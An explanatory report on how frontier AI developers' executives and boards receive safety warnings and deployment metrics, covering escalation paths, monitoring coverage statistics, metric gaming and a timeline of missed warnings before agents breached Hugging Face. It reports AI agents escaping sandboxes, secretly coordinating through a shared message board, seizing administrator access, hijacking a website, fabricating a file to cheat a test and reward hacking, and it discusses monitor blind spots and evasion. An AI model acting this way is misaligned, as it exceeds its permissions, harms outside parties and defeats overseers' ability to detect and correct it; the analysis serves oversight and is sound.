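# How executives and boards at frontier AI developers oversee safety incidents and deployment metrics

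## Who reviews safety inside a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives decide whether to release a model, restrict it or stop work on it, and their boards of directors supervise those executives. Both groups learn of problems mostly through figures, reports and warnings from software and staff, rather than by seeing a model misbehave themselves. Much of their oversight therefore depends on who handles this information before it reaches them and what each of those people has the power to do.

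Much of the safety review inside frontier AI developers happens out of public view. The companies publish policies and sometimes accounts of particular failures, and journalists have uncovered other information. A policy is good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but weaker evidence of what its staff do during an incident.

### The path of a warning

In outline, a monitoring system or an employee notices something odd and alerts an on-call responder, the staff member on shift to handle alerts. The responder can escalate the issue to whoever leads safety or security. That person can escalate it to an executive with the authority to stop the work, and the executive can escalate it to the board.

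OpenAI has published most about the lowest levels of review. According to an October 2026 Business Today article, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company monitors its frontier reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns by trial and reward), its evaluations, and its employees' use of its coding agent, Codex. Probes check a model's internal activity for patterns that may signal a problem. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript to judge whether a person should step in. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three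 minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI reported these timings itself, and they come from a case in which the monitoring worked.

Warnings also come from employees, users, regulators and the press. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, describes how it handles these warnings. Staff follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the problem and look for its root cause, and the company then determines whether it must report the event to the authorities. The description is about a page long and does not list severity levels, name the executive whom response teams must tell, or say when the board must be informed.

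In September 2026, OpenAI set out a separate process for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Researchers report what they have seen to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The process therefore depends heavily on the judgement of a few people.

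Anthropic has a written process for bringing only one kind of warning to its board. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report, anonymously if they like, that the company may be breaking the policy. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not they proved true, and the company must promptly notify it of any that prove true and involve a material safety risk. This rule would not obviously cover a model that breaks out of its test environment while everyone around it follows the policy.

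### What counts as an incident

How far people pass on a warning depends partly on what they call it. A safety incident is an event in which a model, or its use, caused harm or broke a limit set for it. In the best-known example, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer) got past internal controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

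A near miss is an incident that broke a limit or a safeguard but caused no known harm. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite publicly available data. According to The Indian Express, the model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file of its own to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the model acted outside its test to cheat on it, and an executive might want to know that before a model does the same thing where the consequences are more serious.

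Companies can define incidents differently, and the definition can affect what they disclose. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* summarises Reuters reporting that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be right if "security incident" means a breach of somebody's defences, but under a broader definition, taking over a website without permission is plainly an incident. OpenAI has since said it would develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach, which amounts to conceding that the old category was too narrow.

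An incident is a single event, while a deployment metric is a figure that a company regularly measures for a model in use, such as the number of active users, the rate of flagged conversations or the share of agent runs that its monitors examine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests another, the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). A metric can worsen for weeks before a reportable incident occurs.

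Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. For example, OpenAI engineers write software with Codex. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a page from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and release to the public. A review that begins only when someone proposes a launch will miss this stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules that cover part of it. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its staff use if they represent a substantial increase in capability. Anthropic includes an internal model in its regular risk reports if the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of earlier models. It always includes any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

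### Safety frameworks and the rules built on them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Such a policy centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further safeguards or review. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. Critical thresholds mark a new kind of danger and require safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In *Path to Astra*, published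 on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a designation no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and GovAI traces several laws back to them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier AI models. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary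 agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

OpenAI now works from two documents with different harm thresholds. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote with the Californian and European rules in mind, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. An event could therefore trigger OpenAI's legal duties while falling far below the level for which the company designed its own review. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) still described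 the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Who assesses, advises, decides and oversees

Safety review involves assessing the evidence about a model, advising on what to do, deciding, and overseeing the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic assign this work as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Document and date | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025; OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
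| Assesses | Staff who evaluate the model and its safeguards and compile reports | Subject-matter experts on the staff, who draft the risk report |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of the company's own leaders | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outside experts |
| Decides | The CEO, or a person the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversees | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board; for EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also receives the reports and regular briefings |
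| Published trigger for telling the board of an incident | None in either document | Prompt notice of a confirmed policy breach that involves a material safety risk |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI make their own arrangements, and one cannot infer them from these two.

OpenAI's arrangements are less settled. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, parts of which date to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same month it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The OECD source is a machine-written summary of press reports, so it warrants some caution. If it is right, the people who assess risks have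 changed since OpenAI last published its description of the process, in which a "Head of Preparedness" can still propose amendments.

Advisers, decision-makers and overseers have different powers. An adviser studies the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the recipient may reject. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". A decision-maker gives the order and accepts the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. An overseer stands outside management, reviews its decisions and, where the oversight is strong, can overturn them. OpenAI's board, for instance, may reverse a decision or mandate a different course.

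The reason to keep these jobs separate is that a chief executive has legitimate concerns about launch dates, competitors and revenue, which give them a reason to read an ambiguous test result hopefully. An adviser or overseer should be someone without that reason. If one person holds two of the jobs, they have to challenge their own judgment to catch a mistake that two people might have caught by disagreeing.

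When OpenAI's board set up the company's first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it named four directors to lead it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five of the company's technical and policy leaders also sat on it, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The arrangement was defensible as a start, because the committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's own processes, for which inside knowledge is useful, and its recommendations went to the full board. But if the committee had become a permanent overseer, Altman would have been reviewing launches he had approved himself. That September, OpenAI replaced it with an independent board committee that can delay a release, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter and without Altman (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Company leaders still brief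 the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, although it also has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

A less visible overlap remains in the SAG, whose members owe their seats to the leadership they advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair for renewable one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A company spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said the short terms balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". The chair at that time, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at OpenAI for five years. No public evidence shows that a member has softened advice to keep a seat, but the incentive exists. Outsiders would have trouble detecting its effects because OpenAI undertakes to document the SAG's reasoning internally and offers employees only a summary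 of its recommendations on request.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the company's scaling policy, and receives reports of violations. An employee who thinks a deployment violated the policy could therefore end up complaining to the person who approved it. Anthropic has recognized this problem. Staff can also report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, complaints about the officer's own conduct must also go to a board member, and a third party reviews roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. On paper, these protections go further than anything OpenAI has published about the SAG. But they don't limit the officer's power to interpret the policy, and many compliance disputes are about what the policy means.

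Anthropic's directors normally learn of a risk report after the CEO and the officer have approved it. But the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report if the company justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already create. The LTBT is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. The rule brings in more independent judgement when a commercial motive is easiest to present as a safety argument. However, it also has the board and the trustees make a decision they would otherwise oversee, which leaves nobody inside the company to oversee them.

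## Choosing the figures that leaders see

The usual candidates for an executive's weekly report are incident counts, monitoring coverage (the share of model activity that monitors examine), response times, test results near a capability threshold, rates of harmful use, and commercial figures such as users and revenue. Any of these figures can change without a change in the danger, and some can stay flat while the danger grows. Leaders therefore need to know how staff produced each figure.

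### Incidents, coverage and response times

An incident count is useful only if it separates harmful events from near misses and gives each a severity level, which determines who must be told and how quickly. Otherwise a break-in at another company counts the same as a file saved outside its permitted folder. Even a well-graded count depends on how much work the models do, how much of that work anyone checks, how the company defines "incident", and whether staff report what they see. A rise in near misses can be good news if people have started reporting things they used to ignore.

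OpenAI's publications about incidents mostly describe particular cases. The company has promised to disclose misbehaviour regularly, which would help outsiders learn what goes wrong. But readers can't calculate how often misbehaviour occurs from these cases without knowing how many runs the company checked and how many cases it left out.

Monitoring coverage can rise without any improvement in oversight. A company that counts runs can raise its coverage by adding thousands of short, harmless runs that are easy to monitor, while a few week-long research runs go unwatched. It can also raise coverage by excluding systems that are hard to monitor from the total.

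OpenAI's monitoring coverage is public partly because outsiders measured it. In the summer of 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into the company. Counting only models on a par with GPT-5.5 or stronger, the researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's own agents was eligible for monitoring, leaving 6% to 25% ineligible, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Monitors do not necessarily examine all eligible traffic. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI could redact the public summary and that the researchers could not independently disclose what it had cut.

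Time to detect runs from the start of an incident until a person or a monitor notices it. Time to contain runs from detection until the model can do no further damage. Both measures cover only the incidents that someone eventually found. Suppose a company detects nine incidents after ten minutes each and a tenth after 90 days. The median is ten minutes and the average is about nine days, so an executive who sees only the median will miss the incident that most needs explaining. Searching old logs can raise the average by uncovering incidents that went unnoticed for months, even though the search makes the company safer. OpenAI detected its September 2026 breach in 15 minutes, but its median detection time can't be calculated from one incident.

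### What a monitor catches and misses

A hypothetical developer's agents complete 2,000,000 runs a week, of which 20 are seriously unsafe. Its monitor examines 60% of runs. Of the runs it examines, it flags 80% of the unsafe ones (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate).

On average, 12 of the 20 unsafe runs fall within the monitor's coverage, and it flags 80% of those, or 9.6. It also examines about 1,200,000 safe runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,200. That makes about 1,210 alerts for the week, with 125 false alarms for every real problem. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 200 hours, which is full-time work for five people, and with so many false alarms the reviewers might understandably start to skim.

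Nearly all of this monitor's alerts are false because only one run in 100,000 is unsafe, not because the monitor is bad. OpenAI has the same difficulty when it tries to detect distressed ChatGPT users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

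A second check can make the alerts more useful. If it discards 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones, staff are left with 60 false alerts and eight or nine real ones, so about one in eight is real. But the check also misses roughly one more unsafe run a week. OpenAI's layers of probes, reviewing models and investigative agents involve a similar trade-off, and executives should know who decides how to balance it.

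Now suppose that the imaginary developer had covered only 30% of its runs the week before.

| | 30% coverage | 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously unsafe runs | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe runs the monitor examines | 6 | 12 |
| Unsafe runs it catches | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Unsafe runs nobody catches | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| False alerts | about 600 | about 1,200 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 0.8% | about 0.8% |

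If a company detects a larger share of its agents' safety incidents, reported incidents can double even though the agents behave exactly as they did before. An executive who sees only the incident count could wrongly conclude that the company's safety problem is growing.

Dividing the number of detected unsafe runs by coverage and recall removes this effect. In the first week, 4.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8) gives 20 unsafe runs, and in the second, 9.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) also gives 20. The correction assumes that unsafe runs are as common in unmonitored systems as in monitored ones. That's an optimistic assumption, since the unmonitored systems may be new or experimental, and an agent may behave differently if it can tell that it isn't being monitored. The correction also requires an accurate figure for recall, which staff usually have to estimate from unsafe runs they already know about. Those runs may be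 easier to detect than the ones they don't know about.

Numbers this small also vary by chance. If 20 is the long-run average, the weekly catch at 60% coverage will be between 6 and 13 in about four weeks out of five, so a fall from 12 to 7 is weak evidence that a new safeguard works.

### When an audit finds nothing

A company can get round the coverage problem by having people read a random sample of all its agents' runs, monitored or not. If reviewers read 3,000 runs and find no failures, that does not show that the failure rate is zero or negligible.

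If nobody finds a failure in *n* randomly chosen runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If reviewers read 3,000 runs and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, or 2,000 failures across 2,000,000 runs a week. In the example above, where the true number is 20, an audit of 3,000 runs would find no failures about 97% of the time. To rule out more than 20 failures a week, reviewers would have to read 300,000 runs and find none.

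Even these limits hold only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they miss one in five, the upper limit rises to 2,500 runs a week. The rule also works only for random samples, so 3,000 runs from a single reliable product do not give a limit for the whole company.

Random audits are still worth doing because, although they are poor at measuring rare disasters, they would quickly expose a common problem that the monitor misses. An audit line on an executive's page should read "no failures in 3,000 runs, so fewer than about 2,000 a week", which is harder to mistake for zero.

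### Results near a capability threshold

Capability tests estimate what a model could do, whether or not it has done it yet. They matter most near a capability threshold, where a small change in the score can decide whether a model needs more safeguards. But a model will often score higher if testers give it more time, better tools or more attempts, and it may look more capable than it is if it saw the problems in training. A test also stops being informative once a model solves nearly every problem in it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

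Developers publish many test results in system cards, the documents that describe a model at release, but they can be more guarded about the evidence behind a judgement that a model is still safe. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive non-public data so that METR could review the section on automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

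Both can be true, since an early warning should come before the danger. But an executive who read only that the risk was low would miss the more useful half of the finding. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a companion study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That reason doesn't apply to its own leaders, who should see how close a result came to the threshold, how hard the testers tried to push it over, and who disagreed about what it meant.

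### What four developers could show an outsider

A capable agent that is closely monitored might pose no more risk than a weaker one that nobody monitors. No single figure would show this, so someone has to read the capability, monitoring and usage figures together. METR attempted this for four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026.

The report covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the findings of an exercise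 in which a researcher probed one company's defences from inside.

METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected that robustness to grow substantially in the coming months.

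This kind of conclusion is more useful to a chief executive than a list of test scores because it describes something that might happen and what could prevent it. The exercise also showed that four developers could assemble this information when an outsider asked for it, so an executive who can't get the same from their own staff should find out why.

METR acknowledges that its evidence has limits. No company had the right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to release its information, so a fifth company could in principle have joined and left without the public learning of it. Participants could also redact or anonymise information they had shared, and METR noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

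METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. This restraint is understandable, since METR needs the companies to give it access again. But it makes the report better evidence about the four developers as a group than about which of them monitors its agents best.

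### Harmful use and people in distress

Rates of harmful use measure how often people use a model to do damage, for example by writing malware or running a scam. These rates depend on who the users are, how well users disguise their requests and how sensitive the detectors are. If the rate falls after a company bans a thousand fraudsters, the fraudsters may have left, or they may have returned and disguised their requests better.

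A more sensitive threshold can make a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flag more conversations, so the flag rate can rise even if users type exactly what they typed before. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity. OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should.

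OpenAI has also estimated how many users may themselves be at risk. In October 2025 it published the percentages of weekly ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning or intent, or heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Multiplying these percentages by the number of weekly users gives the number of people in each group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), and OpenAI has since reported more than 900 million.

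| Possible sign | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million, if the share has not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column applies the 2025 percentage to a larger user base and is not a new measurement. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used this method in August 2026 to estimate that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent. The extra 150,000 people come entirely from ChatGPT's growth, so the increase is not evidence that its users have become more or less distressed.

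Readers also can't add up the rows, because the same person may appear in more than one. OpenAI calls the shares initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results for such rare events. For instance, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users would add 400,000 people, a third of the suicide figure. Detectors may also miss people who hide their distress. OpenAI did not publish its detectors' error rates with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the figures are too high or too low, or by how much.

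The choice of denominator also matters. An estimated 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts, but only 0.05% of messages do, even though the message figure counts both implicit and explicit signs and the user figure counts only explicit ones. Someone in crisis may send a hundred ordinary messages for each alarming one, so an executive who wants to know how many people need help should look at the share of users.

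OpenAI's most direct control is over how well ChatGPT responds, which none of these shares measures. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about mental health and in those about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the rates before and after, which leaders would need to decide whether the fix was good enough. If 10% of the 1.2 million people in the suicide category had been getting a bad response, a 65% cut would leave 42,000 people still getting one, but if only 1% had, it would leave 4,200.

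OpenAI also reported that the new model met its standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27% for the old model. But as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains, staff built the tests around cases that existing models were not yet handling well, so the old model was bound to score badly. The new model's 8% failure rate on these tests also doesn't measure how often it fails with the public. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model, found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses depending on the category. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

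Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI's estimates give outsiders something to question. Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the public's ignorance on the "intentional opacity" of the big technology companies in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. A rough figure published with its method is better than no figure, as long as anyone who quotes it includes the method.

### Users and revenue

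Commercial figures are a poor direct measure of risk, since a price rise can lift revenue while the models do the same work. They belong on a safety page because they show how far the effects of a failure could reach. If weekly runs rise from 2 million to 4 million and unsafe runs rise from 20 to 30, the rate of unsafe runs falls by a quarter but their number rises by half, so leaders should see both figures.

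User counts can mislead when used to compare developers. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and Google claims more than 750 million active users for Gemini, while outside estimates for Anthropic's Claude range from 18 million to 30 million, according to Mills Rodrigo. Anthropic looks small by that measure, but its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to its filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, compared with more than 950 the year before. One customer of that size could be running thousands of agents but would add very little to a count of users.

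A company preparing to sell shares has to report its revenue accurately because investors and regulators will hold it accountable for the figure, but nobody holds it accountable for its monitoring coverage in the same way. An executive may therefore see a precise, fast-growing revenue figure beside a vague safety estimate and give the revenue figure too much weight. Adding a range to the safety estimate shows how uncertain it is. Omitting the estimate because it is vague would make the problem worse.

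### When a figure becomes a target

Once a manager's bonus or reputation depends on a figure, staff have a reason to improve the figure in whatever way is easiest. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example tells its safety team to halve the number of reported incidents. The team could make the agents safer, which is difficult. It could also cut coverage from 60% back to 30%, or make the monitor less sensitive so that its recall falls from 80% to 40%. Either change would reduce the number of incidents caught each week from 9.6 to 4.8, even though 20 unsafe runs would still take place. The team could make the monitor less sensitive in good faith, because doing so also reduces false alerts, which tired reviewers may see as an improvement.

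Definitions can shift in the same way. OpenAI maintained that its agents' takeover of a German wiki site was not a security incident, so it would not have counted against a target for security incidents. A target for containment time can encourage staff to close cases early. Usage figures can also mislead. Testers liked a 2025 update to GPT-4o, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it flattered people.

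Models, like staff, can respond to targets. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off its monitor, the model may learn to behave better or to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Alerts fall in both cases, so a monitor that plays no part in training is a more trustworthy source for the figures executives see.

Companies need targets, but they can choose ones that are harder to cheat. Targets for work that staff control, such as extending coverage to a named system by a certain date, are safer than targets for the number of incidents found. Staff should report each target with a figure that would get worse if somebody took a shortcut, such as recall with the number of false alerts. People who don't report to the manager concerned should run the random audits. When a definition changes, staff should report figures under both the old and new definitions for a few months,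 so that leaders can see how much of any change comes from the new definition.

### A sample weekly report

The following page is for the executives of the imaginary developer above. It gives a little more detail than the worked example, with whole numbers of incidents and a range around the estimate of unsafe runs.

*Weekly safety report*

Reported incidents doubled this week, from 5 to 10. Monitoring coverage also doubled, which is enough to explain the rise. One incident caused harm when an agent deleted a customer's database, which engineers took five hours to restore from a backup.

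| Figure | This week | Last week | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Includes internal use |
| Monitoring coverage | 60% | 30% | 800,000 runs remain unexamined, mostly in the research cluster |
| Confirmed incidents | 1 with harm, 9 near misses | 0 with harm, 5 near misses | Definitions unchanged |
| Alerts | 1,210 | 605 | Fewer than 1% were real in either week |
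| Estimated unsafe runs, with 95% range | 21 (10 to 38) | 21 (7 to 49) | Assumes unmonitored runs are like monitored ones; nobody has checked |
| Time to detect, median and longest | 12 minutes; 9 days | 14 minutes; 6 hours | The nine-day case came to light in old logs from a newly covered system |
| Time to contain, median and longest | 40 minutes; 5 hours | 35 minutes; 3 hours | The longest case was the deleted database |
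| Random audit | 0 failures in 3,000 runs | 0 failures in 3,000 runs | Each audit still allows about 2,000 failures a week |
| Cyber test, unreleased model | 7 of 10 tasks | 6 of 10 tasks | Warning level is 8; ten tasks are too few to settle it |
| Users flagged for harmful use | 0.02%, or 10,000 people | 0.02%, or 9,800 people | The user base grew; the rate did not |
| Weekly users and revenue | 50 million; $90 million | 49 million; $88 million | For scale |

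Executives must decide whether to extend monitoring to the remaining 800,000 runs, and how quickly. Doing so should catch about six more unsafe runs a week, but it would also produce 800 more false alerts and require four more reviewers. The head of safety wants to extend it to all the runs at once. The head of security would start with the research cluster, whose agents have the widest permissions, and add the rest once the reviewers are in place.

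The testers also want to run 40 more cyber tasks before anyone outside the research team uses the unreleased model. That would take two weeks and delay the model's launch by one week. The product team objects to the delay, but no one has yet found a flaw in the testers' reasons for it.

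## How warnings failed to reach leaders before the Hugging Face breach

A weekly report can only include what staff pass on. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff caught agents misbehaving three times. Each time, the work either continued or soon restarted. On 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the agents had been messaging one another.

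Most of the evidence comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The company was describing its own conduct, though it included dates that make it look bad. The report times the agents' actions almost to the minute but has only a few sentences on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

The agents were working in sandboxes. Some were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards for the test to measure everything the models could do. It allowed some runs limited internet access and others none. Many runs shared Artifactory, an internal store of approved software packages, and agents found they could leave notes there for other agents. OpenAI calls this the message board.

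| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | Responders had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board | 14 before |
| 5 July | Responders had found that agents had administrator-level control of Artifactory | 6 before |
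| 11 July | Nobody had noticed that agents were breaking into Hugging Face, which went on until 13 July | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system | 5 after |
| 19 July | An alert had pointed to an attack on OpenAI's own systems | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI had connected the Hugging Face breach to its own models | 9 after |

### Late May

An agent in training left the first note on the message board on 12 May. It asked other agents for a file it needed, which OpenAI's staff had forgotten to upload, according to Eastland in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

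A team inside OpenAI noticed both the board and the internet access at about that time. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom the team told. The warning may not have reached anyone more senior, or someone more senior may have heard it and let the work continue.

Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting online. Someone at the company certainly knew, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that the information reached anyone who could stop the runs.

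The team may have had innocent reasons for not raising an alarm. OpenAI let some runs use the internet, so an agent being online was not obviously an emergency. Researchers were also used to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen, so the team may have seen this as another bug to fix.

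People familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. They also said that, by default, nobody monitored the system for models under evaluation. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding, not research runs.

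The May observation was the least alarming of the three, but ignoring it may have done the most harm. On 11 June, 16 days later, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model with access to Artifactory, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). This appears to be the model that later led the break-in. OpenAI says the agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while the old board and its route to the internet were available. If someone with authority over training had learned of the board in May, they could have closed it before that training began.

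### 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for ways into other machines on the network. Responders traced the activity to the run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. They did not find the administrator-level access until 5 July, nine days after the agents gained it. An executive who saw only the detection time for the port sweep would have thought the monitoring was working well.

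The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has not said why they gave this advice or who received it. They may have been advising a manager who could have overruled them, or they may in effect have made the decision themselves.

The alert was probably easier to dismiss because ExploitGym is a hacking test. Once responders had traced a hacking alert to it, they seemed to have a full explanation. It was stranger that agents in separate runs were cooperating, but security responders look for intruders and may not have seen why this mattered. This is a guess about their reasoning, but it would explain how competent people could find the message board and leave it running.

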